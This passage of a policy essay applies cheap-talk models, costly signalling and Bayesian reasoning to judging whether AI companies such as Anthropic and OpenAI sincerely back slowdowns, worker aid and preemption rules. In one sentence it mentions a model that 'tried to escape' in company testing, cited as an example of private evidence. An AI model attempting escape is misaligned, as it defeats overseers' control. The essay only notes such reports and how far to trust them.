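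The cutoff of 0.3 comes from a general result that each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With two ranges and a bias of 0.1, the widths are x and x + 0.4. They add up to 1, so x is 0.3. With a bias of 0.25, the widths are x and x + 1, so x is zero, and the company can convey nothing at that bias or above.

By the figures in Heller (2026), *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, even the vague message cuts the government's average loss by nearly two-thirds, from 0.083 if it learns nothing to 0.031 if it hears "below" or "above". But Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, course notes from MIT, that another outcome, called babbling, is always possible. In it, the listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to make them informative. Officials may bring this about if they dismiss everything AI companies tell them.

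The message "below 0.3" is more informative than "above 0.3" because it narrows the danger to a range 0.3 wide instead of 0.7. The company gains when officials think the danger is high, so they learn more when it tells them the danger is low. With a company that wants lighter rules, officials learn more when it tells them the danger is high. If Jensen Huang said that the newest models were too dangerous to train, it would be hard to find a commercial reason for Nvidia to spread that idea, so his warning would deserve a ratio closer to 6 than to 1.5.

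This reasoning requires the analyst to know which direction a company is biased in, and people disagree about that for frontier developers. Amodei's critics think he gains from alarm because it brings him customers and favourable rules, but Deirdre Bosa's argument about valuations implies he loses from it. The bias can also change with the subject and the audience. When Anthropic's economists report little effect on jobs, they undercut the company's advertising to employers but reassure voters and investors.

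Even a heavily biased speaker can sometimes give credible information on a question in which it has no stake. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller can't credibly call both excellent, but he can credibly say which is better, because he earns the same from either. Doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also leaves the customer better off. Similarly, an AI company that wants strict rules regardless of the facts could credibly tell officials whether its models are closer to helping with cyberattacks or with biological weapons, if it would gain equally from rules on either. If one rule would hurt its competitors more, the company's ranking is less trustworthy.

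Officials can also compare experts. Lu (2017) extended the model to several speakers and found that consulting people with small biases in opposite directions helps, though even they won't reveal everything. For AI, officials could ask both a developer that might gain from strict rules and a company that would lose from them. Asking four frontier developers is less useful because in some respects all four are biased the same way.

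### When a cost is real

A company can make itself more believable with a costly signal, an action that would be too expensive for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classified such signals by when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on what happens later. He was writing about threats and promises between countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four types to AI:

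| Type of cost | When the company pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building a large testing facility |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Paying for years of inspections |
| Tied hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | Promising in public to test every model |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the money by keeping its word | Investing in models whose workings people can inspect |

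In Quek's experiments, all four types of costly signal made a sender more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. The experiments measured what observers believed, so they show which signals persuade people, and that information would also be useful to a company that was only pretending to care about safety.

To judge whether a signal is too expensive to fake, an analyst has to compare its cost with what a company would gain by faking it. If looking responsible is worth $500 million to a company, it will fake a signal that costs $100 million but not one that costs $600 million. A large sum can therefore be poor evidence of sincerity when it comes from a very valuable company. In early December Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, so its $40 million in gifts to Public First Action would have paid for themselves if they had raised that value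 by 0.003%. Nobody knows whether they raised it at all, but a purely selfish company might have thought the gamble worthwhile.

The company must also have expected its position to hurt its business. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges to slow down unsettled some of the two companies' business customers, but this is little evidence of the companies' motives unless their executives expected it.

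Finally, the action has to differ from what the company would have done anyway. In September, Sam Altman said he was delaying OpenAI's listing for the sake of safety. Three weeks earlier, on 21 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had carried a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was already considering a listing in 2027. If that report was right, Altman gave up little by announcing the delay, though safety may have been among the reasons for the earlier plan.

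### Five tests of motive

The best place to start is usually with cases where safety and profit conflict. These can mislead an analyst who misjudges which position was profitable, as companies sometimes do. Anyone with a strong opinion will also be tempted to choose the bills that support it. To avoid this, an analyst can list the relevant bills and write down which position each motive would lead the company to take before looking up what it did. Bills with large stakes should count for more, since a company may give up a little on a minor bill to build a reputation it can use on a major one.

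Another test is to compare companies that have seen similar evidence but have different financial interests. If their positions match those interests, money is a plausible explanation. But people choose their business partly by what they believe. Someone who greatly fears uncontrolled AI is unlikely to found a company that gives away its models' weights, so a difference between Anthropic and Meta over open weights may reflect what their leaders believed before they had a financial stake in the issue. A change of position within one company is better evidence. If a developer stopped publishing its weights and only then began to argue that open weights were dangerous, there would be good reason to suspect that its new business model had influenced its view.

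**Timing** is easy to check but also easy to overrate, because a fast-growing company is nearly always close to some financial event. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown, days after it filed confidentially to go public. That looks suspicious, but if a company has six financial events a year, evenly spaced, and an analyst treats the 30 days on either side of each as suspicious, 360 days of the year are suspicious. Timing is more useful when an analyst can predict a particular date from the motive, or when a company took a position long before it stood to profit from it.

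The wording of a proposal shows where money may have influenced it. An analyst can ask how safety would change if each exemption, threshold or deadline were removed. The Washington Examiner article usefully compares this kind of influence to makers of new drugs designing an approval process so expensive that cheap copies never reach the market. Some steps in such a process would protect profits without protecting patients. But a company may also propose its own procedures because it understands them, and it may add a clause against its interests only to bargain it away later. Even a clause that only makes money shows just that the company wants money, which is also true of a company with a high w.

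The last test is what people do when they think nobody is watching. Philip Morris's internal documents revealed more about its motives than its advertisements did. For Amodei, the best evidence of this kind comes from his years at OpenAI. Alexander describes him as leading a safety faction against Greg Brockman's business faction, usually losing, and constantly insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release. This made him no money and, at the time, won him no public praise. Anthropic also says it had an early version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. ChatGPT appeared that November and took the market. Few people then knew how valuable a chatbot would be, so Anthropic may not have realised how much it was giving up.

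Private evidence usually becomes public because someone wanted it to. Former colleagues may hold grudges, and a company is more willing to share accounts that make it look good. Executives who have seen emails from other industries come out in court may also write their own knowing that a judge might read them.

### Why a bad motive does not refute an argument

Even if an analyst applied all these tests and concluded that an AI company cared only about money, she would not know whether its warnings were true. Rejecting a claim because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of a factory owner whose studies show that the factory's pollution is within the legal limit. The owner has an obvious interest in that result, but the studies may be sound.

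*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) explains why we can't conclude that a claim is false just because its source is unreliable. An unreliable source leaves the claim unsupported, but even a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers questions at random, is right about half the time. To infer from its source that a claim is false, one would need a source that is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare.

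If a company would be equally likely to warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger existed, its warning should change nobody's mind. Someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was 10% before the warning should still think so afterwards. People who conclude that AI is safe because Amodei is selling something are wrongly treating his warning as evidence against the danger.

It is also a fallacy to treat a claim as true because it goes against the speaker's interests. Klement imagines a politician whose position on gun control costs her campaign contributions. People may admire her courage, but she could still be wrong. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars when he left Anthropic, which is good evidence that he believes what he says about extinction but much weaker evidence that he is right.

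A related mistake is to reject advice because the adviser doesn't follow it. A neighbour who never exercises may still be right that exercise is healthy. Developers who warn about an AI race while taking part in it are easy to dismiss in this way. Their conduct is relevant to whether they are sincere, but it doesn't make the race less dangerous.

### When motive still matters

Motive matters when an argument relies on somebody's belief. People sometimes reason that the builders of AI know it best and many of them are frightened, so there must be something to be frightened of. Klement considers arguments of this form reasonable as long as the belief's truth best explains why people hold it. A critic can fairly answer that owning shares, the influence of colleagues or the wish to feel important better explains the builders' fear. If the critic is right, the fear is not much evidence of danger,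 but any other arguments for the danger are unaffected.

Companies also have evidence that nobody else can see, such as how an unreleased model behaved in tests. If a company reports that its model tried to escape, or that it didn't, officials have to decide how far to trust the report, taking the company's interests into account.

Legislators depend on companies when they draft the details of a law, because few congressional staff know how long a proper safety test takes or what it costs. DuPont, for example, was right about limiting CFCs but wrong about the timetable. An official who suspected DuPont's motives had good reason to get a second opinion on the deadline, though not to doubt that the ozone hole was real.

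A company's motive matters most when nobody can enforce its promise. A developer that paused only because pausing was good for its image will resume when pausing no longer helps its image. Olson calls the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content decisions largely toothless, and cites it as a warning about self-regulation in technology. If a government agency can inspect a developer and fine it heavily, the public needs to worry much less about why the developer made the promise.

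### How outside evidence helps

The more an analyst can learn from other sources, the less a company's motives matter. Suppose she starts with a 10% belief that a new model is dangerous. An independent test then gives a result that is ten times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it isn't, which raises her belief to 53%. The developer also warns that the model is dangerous. If she considers that warning 1.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it isn't, her belief rises to 62%. If she later decides that the developer warns about everything and discards its warning, she returns to 53%, because she still has the test result.

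Outside checks also change what companies say. Navin Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with an older kind of model in which the listener can verify information, so the speaker can stay silent but can't lie. Silence can then be revealing. Imagine that five developers have run the same safety test and that anyone can verify a published score. The developer with the best score publishes it. Officials then assume that the silent ones did worse, so the second best gains by publishing too, and so on, until self-interest alone has led all but the worst to publish.

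It works only if officials know that the test took place. The easiest way for a developer to hide a bad result is never to mention the test, which is a strong argument for the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, regardless of who profits from it. The evaluators must also be independent. Competitors distrust METR's ties to Anthropic, and Olson reports that some people with Washington connections are considering setting up their own evaluation groups. Those groups wouldn't have METR's ties, but they might have political ones.

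On the wider question of whether AI could cause a catastrophe, analysts can use surveys of academic researchers, published experiments and incidents with victims outside the AI companies. In one such incident, Hugging Face could tell that someone had broken in without relying on OpenAI's account.

### The slowdown call

A joint slowdown is a poor case for telling a safety motive from an economic one, because a developer that feared a disaster and one that wanted to save money would both prefer it to slowing down alone. If an analyst thinks Amodei had a 0.6 probability of writing his September essay under a safety motive and 0.4 under an economic one, the essay should raise her estimate of the probability of a safety motive only from 50% to 60%.

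Comparing companies' positions with their finances helps a little. Nvidia opposed a slowdown, as one would expect from a company that sells chips. The developers that supported one included OpenAI, which was rapidly using up cash, and Google, which had plenty, so a need to save on training can't explain why all of them agreed. But they did share an interest in keeping their lead and in avoiding a crackdown on terms set by others. Berkowitz suggests that supporting a slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid such a crackdown. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI.

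The timing fits several explanations. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. That is a good reason to change his mind at some point, but it doesn't explain why he did so in September 2026. The faster progress since the summer and the July break-in explain the date better. So does the upcoming share sale, though Anthropic had been preparing for it since at least June.

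The essay's promise that pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage" is the obvious place to look for Anthropic's interests. Anthropic's immediate promise to admit embedded evaluators is stronger evidence than the rest of the essay if the evaluators are free to publish what they find, because a company with a great deal to hide would be uncomfortable making that promise.

The best evidence that concern about safety is one of Amodei's real motives is what he did at OpenAI, where by 2017 he was already pressing for developers to cooperate. It would be hard to give this evidence a likelihood ratio below 3, which together with the essay would raise the probability of that claim from 50% to about 82%. There is much less evidence about whether he would have designed the same plan if Anthropic had been in fourth place.

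Altman should be assessed separately, because his positions have changed with the government in power and delaying OpenAI's stock market listing was probably not much of a sacrifice for him.

### The worker-aid proposals

The proposals for displaced workers are close to pure cheap talk, because they cost almost nothing to publish and no bill that would make either company pay is close to passing. On the day Anthropic published its June proposals, Axios predicted that people would accuse the company of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

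If Congress were about to vote on a tax on AI sales, the tax would be a case where Anthropic's safety argument and its interests diverge. Until then, the most informative part of Anthropic's proposal is the very high unemployment rate at which it would consider such a tax. The safety net would need money long before unemployment got that high, so concern for workers doesn't easily explain the threshold. But Anthropic may sincerely believe that a special tax would do more harm than good when disruption is milder.

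The timing of the companies' proposals is more useful than a comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI, which adds little because the two have similar stakes and made similar proposals. Altman and Amodei had both proposed some redistribution before voters were putting much pressure on their companies.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic said it was prepared to back its framework on job losses with significant funding. Its $200 million for research is a real cost, but Anthropic earns that much in a little over a day at its third-quarter rate. An analyst could reasonably conclude that Anthropic takes job losses seriously, but would still have almost no idea how much it would pay to help people who lose their jobs.

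### The split over federal preemption

Preemption is the best test of the three, because a ban on state AI laws would have saved every developer money, yet the companies disagreed about it. Amodei opposed the ten-year ban a year before Anthropic filed for its share sale, and doing so put him in conflict with an administration that could hurt his company. A developer that wanted only profit might have done the same to look responsible, but it could have got most of that benefit by saying nothing. A developer sincerely concerned about safety therefore seems 3 or 4 times as likely to oppose the ban as one that wanted only profit.

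Amodei's alternative to the ban on state AI laws makes his opposition to it somewhat weaker evidence that he put safety ahead of Anthropic's interests. According to *In 10 years, all bets are off*, a 2025 article on his opposition to the ban, he wanted a federal transparency standard that would write the leading developers' existing practices into law and could have replaced state laws. So he was willing to give up state regulation in exchange for a rule that Anthropic already followed. He also argued that companies might become less open as their models improved, and that a law would prevent this. That is a sensible safety reason, and it applies to Anthropic as much as to other companies.

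A company's request for federal preemption of state laws is only weak evidence against its sincerity, because a sincere developer can also prefer a single national law. The request therefore deserves a likelihood ratio only a little below 1. It is stronger evidence when the company offers little to replace the state laws, as OpenAI did in 2025.

The Senate draft that combines preemption of state laws with a power to block unsafe models could provide a clearer test of a company's motives if its sponsors had to weaken the safety rules to win votes. A company that supported the bill at every stage would have shown that it mainly wanted preemption. One that withdrew its support when the blocking power was removed would have given up relief from state laws over the loss of a rule that could stop its own products.
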